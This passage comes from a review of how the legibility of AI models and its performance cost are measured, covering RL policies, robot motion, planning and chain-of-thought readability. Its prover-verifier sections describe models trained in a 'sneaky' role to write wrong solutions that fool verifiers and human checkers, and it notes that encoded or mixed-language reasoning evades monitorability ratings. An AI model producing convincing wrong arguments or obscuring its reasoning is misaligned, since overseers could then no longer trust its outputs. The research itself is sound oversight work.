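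To get these scores, a measurer has to impose the time limit while people work, because counting late answers from untimed work as failures ignores that people speed up when timed. In Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment, people who saw the advice first averaged 76 seconds per puzzle without a timer, and many of their answers would have missed a 60-second limit. People with a timer averaged 41 seconds and scored almost as well. Each limit also needs its own group of people. In an earlier experiment with 159 participants, Swaroop and colleagues alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and people who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it was removed.

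## Testing agents that act over many steps

A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as which engine a lunar lander should fire. Most policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The performance score is usually the *return*, the total reward over one full run. Each action changes the next situation, so a person can understand every choice and still be surprised by where the agent ends up.

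An evaluator may have to answer any of four questions:

- What will the agent do next?
- What whole course of action will it take?
- What goal is it pursuing?
- Will it fail?

The grandmasters who tried to match AlphaZero's moves were answering the first of these questions. A policy can pass on one and fail on another.

### From one action to a whole course

If a person predicts each action correctly with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting all $n$ actions is $p^n$. At 95% per action, that gives

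$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

for a course of 20 steps. With a pass mark of 80%, the policy passes easily when the unit is one action and fails badly when it is the whole course. Predicting 80% of 20-step courses would take 98.9% accuracy per action.

Errors in predicting an agent's actions are rarely independent, because people misunderstand particular situations and those situations cluster. Someone who predicts 95% of individual actions correctly will predict 95% of whole sequences of actions perfectly if all the errors fall in one sequence out of 20, but will predict none perfectly if every sequence contains a situation the person always gets wrong. Researchers who want to know how well people predict whole sequences therefore have to test that directly.

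Scores also depend on whether people see each new situation before predicting the next action. If they have to predict the whole sequence of actions in advance, one early mistake leads them to imagine situations the agent never reaches, and their later predictions tend to be wrong too. These later errors lower the share of actions predicted correctly, but not the share of sequences predicted perfectly, because the first mistake already rules out a perfect prediction. If chance affects the environment, even someone who knows the policy exactly can't predict the whole sequence in advance.

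Multiple-choice questions make the task easier. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), participants watched a video of a simulated car and picked its next set of actions from five options, including "none of the above". Random guessing is right 20% of the time however long the set is, and a person who is sure of one distinctive action may be able to rule out most of the options.

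A repetitive agent can pass any of these prediction tests. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent that took the same action in all 173,506 situations it met in the game Ms. Pac-Man. Anyone who noticed this could predict the agent perfectly, so a test should also report the score for always guessing the most common action.

### Policies distilled into trees and programs

Researchers in interpretable reinforcement learning usually define legibility by the form of the policy. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) expressed policies for a car-racing game in a small programming language. They first trained a neural network to drive, then searched for a readable program that behaved as much like it as possible. This is a form of *distillation*, in which a simpler model learns to imitate a more complex one.

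The simplest way to distil a policy is to record what the network does and fit a tree to the recordings. The tree then learns only from situations the network reached, so a mistake may take it into unfamiliar situations where it makes more mistakes. DAgger instead runs the tree, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, adds those actions to the data and fits the tree again. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that this worked better than the simpler method.

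The share of actions on which a distilled policy agrees with the original is a poor substitute for its return, because mistakes build up over many steps. Qian and colleagues distilled one lunar-lander network into a tree that agreed with it in 78% of situations and a logistic regression that agreed in 73%. The tree achieved 46% of the network's return and the regression 198%, so choosing by agreement would have selected the worse policy. The regression's higher return also suggests that the network was not very good.

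Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into roughly 40,000 policies of four kinds: linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose branches test weighted sums of features, and small neural networks. They scored legibility without people, using the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the work of following a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading all of it. Like rule count, size can penalize a big tree that is quick to use.

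Before measuring, they "unfolded" every policy into plain Python, with each sum written out. Without this step, policies of the same kind but very different sizes got almost the same scores. One unfolded policy drives a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With position $x$ and velocity $v$, it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

$$\begin{aligned}
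\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{do nothing:}\quad & -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

At $x = -0.5$ and $v = 0.02$, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. At $v = -0.02$ they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. Around that position, the policy more or less pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. A person who spots this can predict most actions without arithmetic, but neither the running time nor the size reflects this shortcut.

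For each task, Kohler and colleagues ran the best policy of each kind for 100 new episodes.

| Task | Numbers describing a situation | Return that counts as solving it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 200 | A small neural network gave the best trade-off |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 17 | 3,000 | Some relatively simple policies solved it |
| Pong | 20 | 14 | A tree gave the best trade-off |
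| Seaquest (a submarine game) | 180 | 2,000 | No distilled policy solved it |

On LunarLander, the policy could be simplified up to a point without losing performance. On Pong, only fairly simple policies solved the game, perhaps because simplicity kept them from overfitting. On Seaquest, none of these small policies solved the game. The thresholds for solving a game are partly a matter of judgement, since Kohler and colleagues lowered some that they found too strict.

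No kind of policy was the most legible on both running time and size. Trees ran faster than networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of studies with people. The support is loose because the studies they cite compared classifiers, and the finding that trees are easier for people than equations matches running time better than size. They also point out that a person may have to reread the policy at every step, a problem specific to policies. Adding up the running time over an episode left their trade-offs unchanged, but in some tasks the length of the episode depends on the policy.

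### Trying the trees on people

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested 15 people on a tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network, all for balancing a pole on a moving cart. Participants worked out what each policy would do in five situations. They finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both more interpretable and usable. The researchers had reduced the network's weights to two values to spare people the arithmetic. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The study reports ratings and times but not how often people chose the right action, so it doesn't show whether the tree would meet a pass mark for accuracy.

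The same paper shows how much return a readable policy can lose. The researchers trained trees and lists with soft branches, which blend several outcomes, and then converted them into ordinary ones with yes-or-no tests. If only policies with yes-or-no tests count as legible, the cost formula gives:

| Task | Best return of any policy | Best return of a readable one | Legibility cost |
|---|---|---|---|
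| Balancing a pole | 500 | 499.5 | 0.5 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 | −78.4 | 176.3 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −32.0 | −36.4 | 4.4 |
| StarCraft II skirmish | 11.3 | 4.2 | 7.1 |

The participants saw only policies for the pole-balancing task, where the cost of legibility is almost zero, and were not tested on the lunar-lander tree, where the cost is very large. That large cost may also come more from how the network was converted into a tree than from a real conflict between legibility and performance, since Qian and colleagues distilled a different lunar-lander network into a logistic regression that kept 99% of its return. A poor search for legible policies inflates the measured cost, as it does for classifiers.

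Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out a decision tree's next action in four Ms. Pac-Man situations. The tree used numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen, such as "feature 13", which have no stated meaning. A person can compare these numbers with thresholds and name the right action without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. The paper shows trees cut to three levels for readability but reports returns for the full trees. Measuring the cost of legibility requires a comprehension score and a return for the same policy.

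### Inferring the goal

In robotics, "legible" has a narrower meaning. Someone clearing a table next to a robot may not care how its arm computes each movement, but needs to know early which cup it is reaching for. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished legibility from predictability and found that the two can conflict. Motion is legible if an observer can infer its goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

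Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score the legibility of a path $\xi$ as

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

- $G^*$ is the robot's true goal.
- $\xi_{S \to \xi(t)}$ is the part of the path from the start $S$ to the robot's position at time $t$.
- $P$ is the probability that the observer gives to the true goal after seeing that part.
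- $f(t)$ is a weight that favours early moments, for example the time remaining.

Dividing by the total weight makes the score an average between 0 and 1. To calculate $P$, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects efficient movement. When the robot has reached point $Q$, the probability of any goal $G$ is

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\, P(G)$$

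where $C$ is the cost of the path so far, $V_G$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from a given point, and $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The fraction compares going to $G$ by way of the observed path with going there directly. A goal loses probability if the path so far would be a wasteful way to reach it.

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) on a floor measured in metres. Its goal is at (3, 4), and the only other plausible goal is at (0, 5). Both goals are 5 metres away and equally likely. Cost is the distance travelled. The robot can go straight to its goal, or travel 3 metres sideways and then 4 metres forwards, 7 metres in all.

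| Distance travelled | Probability of the true goal, direct path | Probability of the true goal, detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 56% | 65% |
| 2 m | 65% | 78% |
| 3 m | 76% | 86% |

The direct path first approaches both goals, so the observer can't tell which one the agent is heading for. The detour is longer because its first 3 metres lead away from the wrong goal. At constant speed, and weighted by the time remaining, the direct path scores 0.63 and the detour 0.76. If these are the only candidates and the pass mark is 0.7, the legibility cost is 2 metres of extra travel. A gentler curve might pass with less extra travel.

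With two goals and Dragan and Srinivasa's cost function, bending the path further always raises its legibility score, no matter how absurd the path becomes. They therefore limited the path's cost and tested several limits with people.

In their first experiment, 432 participants watched a dot, a robot or a human arm move and stopped the video when they knew the goal. A score that rewarded early correct guesses averaged 6.75 for the more legible paths and 5.73 for the more predictable ones, a significant but small difference. For the robot, the supposedly predictable path did not match people's expectations any better than the legible one. The researchers asked five other people how they expected the robot to reach and got five different answers. This disagreement is a problem for the formula, which depends on knowing what the observer considers efficient.

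The second experiment used the dot and seven cost limits. People's scores rose as the limit went from its minimum to 40. Higher limits allowed costlier paths that scored higher on the legibility formula, but people's scores did not improve further. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They inferred the goal more confidently at a limit of 40 than at 320, where more of them thought the dot was heading for neither goal.

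### Plans made of separate actions

The same idea applies to plans, such as the order in which to load a truck. Persiani and Hellström (2026) tested it in nine standard planning domains in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. The paper appeared online in October 2026, but Persiani's publication list, *Thesis Contents*, places it at a 2021 workshop.

Their simulated observer also assumes that the agent acts efficiently. For each possible goal, it divides the length of the shortest plan by that of the shortest plan containing the actions seen so far. If those lengths are 8 and 10 steps, the ratio is 0.8, and goals with higher ratios become more probable. The program generated up to 200 plans for the true goal, which was one of four candidates, and picked the plan that made this goal clearest on average over its steps.

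Persiani and Hellström also varied what the observer could see by randomly hiding a share of the actions and their details. The table gives the chosen plan's legibility and length as multiples of the optimal plan's, with no penalty for long plans.

| Domain | Legibility, nothing hidden | Length, nothing hidden | Legibility, 80% hidden | Length, 80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 1.44 |
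| Blocks world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.59 | 5.83 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.12 | 2.59 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.37 |

On the campus, a plan 10% longer was 32% more legible, but on the grid, a plan 35% longer was barely more legible. The assumed observer mattered as much as the domain. In logistics, hiding most of the information from the observer removed nearly all the legibility gained from a longer plan. In intrusion detection, a longer plan didn't help an observer who saw everything, but it did help one who couldn't see most of the information.

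Measuring a legibility cost requires the shortest plan that is clear enough, but the program looked for the clearest plan, so these lengths are not yet legibility costs. In blocks world, a mild penalty on length cut the plan from 6.24 to 2.54 times the optimal length and still left it 24% more legible. Length also depends on the number of candidate plans. Raising that number from 50 to 200 increased the average legibility gain across all domains and observers from 1.31 to 1.54, and the average length from 1.36 to 2.09.

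Persiani and Hellström did not show any of these plans to people, and they leave human judgement to future work. A legibility of 3.08 does not mean that three times as many people would guess the goal. Some of the longest plans gained their legibility by repeating loops of actions, and a person watching a robot do that might well think it was broken. *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021) presents a related method for settings where actions have uncertain effects, and reports initial evidence that people interpret behaviour better when the agent has optimized it for legibility.

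### Will it fail?

Someone supervising a robot may need to know only whether to stop it, and predicting its actions is not enough to decide that. A person can predict that a lander will fire its main engine at each of the next ten steps without knowing whether the burns will slow it down in time.

Counting how often people step in before a robot fails is an imperfect test of whether they can predict the failure, because they also step in for other reasons. In a pilot study for *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm through three tasks, and they intervened when its progress seemed slow. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people and note that the decision to intervene does not always match whether the robot succeeds or fails. A cleaner test is to pause the run at a set point,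 ask people whether the agent will fail, and then let it continue without help to find out.

The hit rate and false alarm rate from error detection apply here too, but continuous supervision gives the supervisor more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a supervisor wrongly stops a sound agent at 2% of steps, independently. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one wrong stop is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%. A supervisor who scores very well on individual steps would therefore still interrupt a third of the runs that were going well.

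## Testing the written reasoning of language models

Language models usually write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Most research on the legibility of these texts tests whether a reader can tell a right solution from a wrong one. This is a different ability from understanding how the model reached its answer. A teacher can find the mistake in a pupil's long division without knowing whether the pupil worked it out or copied it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this distinction explicitly in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, where a legible solution is one that a reader can verify while ignoring how the model reasoned.

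### The origin of the legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, its accuracy rose, but it began to write longer solutions in which it worked through each question in several ways. Its solutions became largely unintelligible late in training.

To keep the solutions checkable, they set up a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. The verifier in their main runs had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation. Each round of training has three steps:

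1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, so the same trick is less likely to work in the next round.

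The game is designed to achieve two properties, which neural networks reach only approximately. *Completeness* means the helpful prover solves the problem and the verifier accepts the solution. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those written to fool it.

The reward that worked best depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

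$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores below average gets −1, while a wrong one that scores 0.3 above average gets −0.3. The reward therefore puts being convincing ahead of being correct. Kirchner and colleagues chose this because a reward that put correctness first made the verifier less robust.

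The verifier's size also mattered. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation gave similar results. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read, and a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate provers whose solutions were also hard to read. Poorly tuned settings may explain some of these differences.

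### The test with people

To find out whether solutions written for a small model also suit people, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether each whole solution was valid, not only its final answer. Contractors had at most 45 seconds per solution, could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and had to guess if time ran out. Everyone saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and worked for at most four hours. The researchers excluded four contractors whose results were indistinguishable from guessing, and collected 15,983 judgements.

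OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging highly optimized solutions as when judging less optimized ones. It also reports that the game improved accuracy half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60% for the game and 80% for rewarding correct answers alone, which would put the initial model at about 40%.

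| Training | Model's accuracy | People's accuracy as judges | People's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, lightly trained on human-written mathematics | About 40% (implied) | High | Fast |
| Reward for correct answers only | About 80% | Nearly twice as many errors | Noticeably slower |
| Prover–verifier game, final round | About 60% | Matches the initial model | Improved over the rounds |

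Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a *legibility tax*. If people must be able to judge a model's solutions at least as well as they judged the initial model's, the best model that meets this standard scores 60%, and the legibility tax is 20 percentage points.

A fixed pass mark could give a different answer, because people's errors double whether their accuracy falls from 90% to 80% or from 80% to 60%. With a pass mark of 75%, the model trained only for correctness would pass in the first case, making the measured cost of legibility zero, and fail in the second.

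The decline was largest on questions the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. Excluding contractors who did no better than chance probably made every model look somewhat more legible than it would be to an unselected group.

The main test also used only the helpful prover's solutions, so the wrong answers were mistakes, not attempts to deceive. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors with a one-minute limit became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This is weak evidence, since the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and may have tired or learned. Still, a reader who can rely on the helpful prover's text may be easier to deceive with the sneaky prover's, and the same model could fail a test of deliberate deception.

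### Why the tax may be too high

Kirchner and colleagues warn that their measurement may be "overly pessimistic". Their prover works out the answer and explains it in the same text, so pressure to write for a small verifier can restrict the reasoning it needs to find the answer. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification.

Other features of the experiment may also have raised the measured cost of legibility. The helpful prover lost accuracy towards the end of each round, possibly because it and the sneaky prover were a single network with different instructions. The reward's preference for convincing solutions may have reduced accuracy somewhat. The set of candidates was also incomplete. An earlier version of the model trained only for correctness might have scored above 60% and still been readable, but the researchers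 knew of no principled way to decide when to stop its training.

### Leaving the solver alone

Kim and Lee implemented the suggestion about a second model. They first trained a *solver* only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A *translator* rewrote each of the solver's solutions for a small verifier and earned reward only if it kept the solver's answer. A *sneaky translator* received the true answer and tried to argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and both translators started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the verifier started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model.

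| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

If every trained system except the solver on its own counts as legible, the measured cost of legibility is 0.1 percentage points when the translator is among the candidates and 34.7 percentage points when it is not.

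The high accuracy follows almost directly from the design, because the translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test cases and so could hardly lose accuracy, however readable its text was. The evidence for legibility has to come from the verifier, and there is less of it. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training to find arguments that fooled the verifier, so the verifier had become more robust. A preliminary run with an even smaller verifier produced only limited improvements in the text.

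Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, but they did not test them with people. Their results therefore show that the cost vanishes when a small model is the verifier, not that it vanishes for human readers. The comparisons between SimEvals and crowd workers showed that a program can pass a test that people fail. The translator also has to defend the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of the test set. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that, when it defends a wrong answer, it does the same job as the sneaky translator. People could find a tidy argument for a wrong answer harder to reject than the solver's original text.

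The 34.7-point gap also doesn't confirm the size of the original tax. The models were much smaller than OpenAI's, and the prover in the older method could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee suggest that this inability could be another main cause of the loss. If so, letting the prover reason privately first might remove much of the tax without a translator.

Changing how a solution is displayed also does not change the solver. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to check ten solutions each to grade-school problems, deciding whether each solution was correct and, if not, finding the faulty step. Each person saw the solutions in one of four formats, all with the same underlying reasoning.

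| Format | Accuracy at finding errors | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| Text in highlighted steps, shown one at a time | 80.6% | About 60 s |
| Lines of simplified program code | 82.5% | About 60 s |
| Diagram of linked quantities | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

With a pass mark of 80%, plain text fails and the other formats pass, even though the model's accuracy is the same in every format. An evaluator who tested only plain text would reject a solution that people can check in another format.

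Nine tenths of the solutions in the researchers' pool contained a planted error, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms. The solutions were also orderly and only four to seven steps long, and a diagram might not make the rambling text that comes from training only for correctness readable. People averaged almost 65 seconds on plain text, while OpenAI's contractors had 45. Locating the faulty step takes extra time, but a longer limit might have let some of OpenAI's less readable solutions pass, which would have lowered the tax.

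### How people rated DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is an openly available model that writes a long reasoning trace before each answer. Developers often train smaller models on such traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the traces that help a model most are also the clearest to people.

One study trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using 3,798 examples with one of four kinds of reasoning trace. These were R1's original traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and short traces that a program built from the relevant facts. Training on R1's original traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, with the largest gain for the smallest model. For all four, the program's traces led to lower accuracy than the summaries and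 explanations did.

Separate groups of 25 people then read five examples of one kind of trace and rated each example on a five-point scale after reading it.

| Trace | "I understood the reasoning" | Could follow each step without confusion | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's original | 3.46 | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.55 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.27 | 4.28 | 2.92 |
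| Built by a program | 4.56 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

If a trace needs a rating of at least 4 to count as legible, R1's original traces fail and the other three kinds pass. Three of the four small models then lose some accuracy, but Qwen3-8B loses none because its best result came from the summaries or the explanations.

These figures are participants' ratings, not measures of whether they could catch an error or predict an answer. R1's traces may be tiring to read and still contain what a careful reader needs to find a mistake. Ratings were a poor guide to performance in the prediction tests, and there is no evidence that they would be a better guide here. The loss in accuracy was measured in small models trained on the traces. R1 itself might lose more or less if its developers trained it to write clearly.

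### Automatic ratings of legibility

A language model can rate far more reasoning than people can read. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score reasoning traces from 0 to 4 on two properties. They define *legibility* as whether the user can follow the text, which must be in the language of the question, and *coverage* as whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

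Under automatic rating, DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% of the maximum for legibility and 98.1% for coverage. People in the study by Bhambri and colleagues rated the same model 3.46, only 62% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top. With a pass mark of 90%, R1 would pass only under the automatic rating.

The two studies used different questions, but the different definitions alone could explain much of the gap. The automatic rating does not penalize a trace for being long or for exploring wrong paths, as long as a reader can follow it. The people judged how easy and how demanding the trace was to read. Emmons and colleagues also found that their rating drops to between 0% and 50% of the maximum when someone encodes the text, replaces words with nonsense or mixes languages. This shows that the rating detects gibberish, but text that isn't gibberish can still be tiring to read.

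All five models in the study scored above 97% for legibility, so a pass mark of 95% would exclude none of them and the measured cost of legibility would be zero. Emmons and colleagues rated only solutions with correct answers, to keep a model's confusion on hard problems from affecting the score. As a result, the rating can't show whether a reader would notice a wrong answer.

### Legibility to a weaker model

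Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, define legibility by what a weaker model can do with a trace. They show it the first part of a trace that led to a correct answer and ask it to finish the problem. The main score, first-order transfer utility, averages its accuracy over many cut-off points:

$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mu(x)$$

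Here $X$ is the set of cut-off points and $\mu(x)$ is the weak model's accuracy after seeing the first $x$% of the trace. If its accuracy is 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% after the first, second, third and fourth quarters of the trace, the transfer utility is 60%.

Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 openly available models on 84,396 traces from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. A trace that states the answer in its first sentence would score very well, so they recalculated the scores using only the part of each trace before the answer first appears. The ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

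| Model | Accuracy | Rank for short traces | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Suppose a model counts as legible only if it ranks in the top half of the 12 models. By transfer utility, GPT-OSS-120B fails and the best models that pass are 70% accurate, so the legibility cost is 11 percentage points. If the models are ranked by length instead, GPT-OSS-120B passes and the cost is zero. It would also pass by the automatic rating, where it scores 99.7%.

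Roytburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy and transfer utility trade off, but the correlation is only −0.39. Two of the most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, rank first and third for transfer utility. The models also differ in size, training and developer, so the 11 points can't be attributed to legibility alone.

Continuing a solution and checking one are different skills, so the researchers also asked weak models to judge whether complete traces were correct. On mathematics, traces from models with higher transfer utility were easier to judge. Transfer utility's correlation with precision, the share of rejected traces that were wrong, was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. On the logic puzzles with planted errors, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. On the science questions, no positive relationship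 remained after the researchers accounted for length.

Their explanation is that a small model can recheck a line of algebra but not a chemistry fact it never learned. Transfer utility may therefore be a reasonable proxy for error detection in mathematics when a weak model is the evaluator. The study did not include human readers, who might have trouble in other places.

### Understanding how the model got there

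Understanding why a model gave an answer takes more than a solution that can be checked. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can summarize the strategy a reasoning trace describes, which is a modest version of this understanding. Its 18 participants summarized the strategy more accurately and with less perceived effort when they saw the trace as an interactive timeline or a set of nested boxes instead of raw text. The paper does not claim that the trace matches the computation inside the model.

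Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave readers a harder task. To find which sentences in a trace depended on which, they deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted sentence. They then showed 80 graduates a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on.

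The problems were simple enough for any participant to solve, but participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, and nobody reached 50%. They scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on traces from Qwen3-32B. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who took longer did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

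The test may be stricter than most users need. In one example, the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" mattered under the test because removing it changed the model's next sentence from stating a distance to planning what to find first. That change probably made no difference to the answer.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure each step's effect on the answer instead. At every point in a trace they let the model continue 50 times and count how often it reaches the same final answer. The importance of a step is

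$$A = Q - V$$

where $V$ is the probability of that answer before the step and $Q$ is the probability after it. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, the probability did not change. The second time, it rose from about 52% to 94%, because the model had found a wrong sign. Nothing in the wording of the two sentences marks one as more important.

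Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the steps that changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points. Capable models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allows. A model trained specifically for the task came close to that maximum on traces with wrong answers but stayed far below it on traces with right answers. An auditor who reads only the steps that look important could therefore miss the one that decided the answer, even when the solution is easy to grade.

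## Calculating and reporting the cost

The definition of legibility, the test, the evaluators and the time budget all affect which models pass. To compare their effects, suppose a lender has five models that predict whether a small business will repay a loan. The lender tests them on credit analysts and on shopkeepers with no training in finance. Both groups see the full structure of four models but only the outputs of the fifth, an ensemble of hundreds of trees.

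| Candidate | Accuracy | Meets size limit | Forward simulation, lay people | Forward simulation, experts | Error detection, lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 92% | No | 55% | 60% | 72% |
| Additive model | 91% | No | 60% | 81% | 58% |
| Decision tree | 89% | No | 82% | 93% | 61% |
| Sparse linear model | 87% | Yes | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Rule list | 84% | Yes | 95% | 98% | 66% |

Evaluators had 60 seconds per question. Guessing scores 50% on every test. When lay people have 15 seconds for forward simulation, they reach 80% accuracy only with the rule list.

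The cost is the accuracy of the best candidate, here always 92%, minus the accuracy of the best candidate that passes.

| Requirement | Best model that passes | Legibility cost |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Sparse linear model | 5 points |
| Lay people predict 80% of outputs in 60 seconds | Decision tree | 3 points |
| Lay people predict 85% in 60 seconds | Rule list | 8 points |
| Lay people predict 80% in 15 seconds | Rule list | 8 points |
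| Experts predict 80% in 60 seconds | Additive model | 1 point |
| Lay people score 70% on error detection | Ensemble | 0 |

The size limit selects the sparse linear model, whose output lay people predict correctly only 70% of the time. It excludes the tree, which is 2 points more accurate and whose output they predict correctly 82% of the time. A lender that relied on the limit would get a less accurate model that its customers understand less well.

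As the pass mark for lay people rises, the cost goes up in steps. It is zero for marks up to 55%, 1 point up to 60%, 3 points up to 82% and 8 points up to 95%. Above that, no model passes and the cost is undefined. Raising the mark from 65% to 80% therefore doesn't change the cost, but raising it from 82% to 83% adds 5 points. If the lender publishes every candidate model's scores, readers who prefer a different mark can work out the cost themselves.

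Lay people barely beat guessing when they predict the ensemble's output, so the zero cost for error detection does not mean that they understand the ensemble. If the lender requires 80% on forward simulation and 70% on error detection, no candidate passes both.

A cost in percentage points can also sound smaller than it is. Out of 1,000 applications, the ensemble gets 80 wrong and the tree gets 110 wrong, so a cost of 3 points means 38% more mistakes.

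### A real case from public policy

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured both performance and understanding on two public policy problems. One was to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that a school could tutor up to a quarter of them. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least \$645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect up to a quarter of them. For each problem, the researchers trained three black boxes and four models of types usually called interpretable.

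They recruited 168 people for each problem, from education or the property business. Each person used one black box and one interpretable model. The black box was a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, with or without a SHAP chart of what drove each output. The interpretable model was either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram. Everyone also saw how important each feature was to the model overall. For each model, participants predicted the output for one pupil or house and then, for another, named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

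Participants' understanding of the black boxes and the interpretable models did not differ significantly on either task for either problem, and they found the interpretable models more confusing. They were best at predicting the random forest's output, without SHAP on the pupil problem and with it on the housing problem. They were worst at naming the most important feature when they were given the decision tree, because many picked whatever was at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch.

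The size of the performance gap depended on the metric, as the housing results show.

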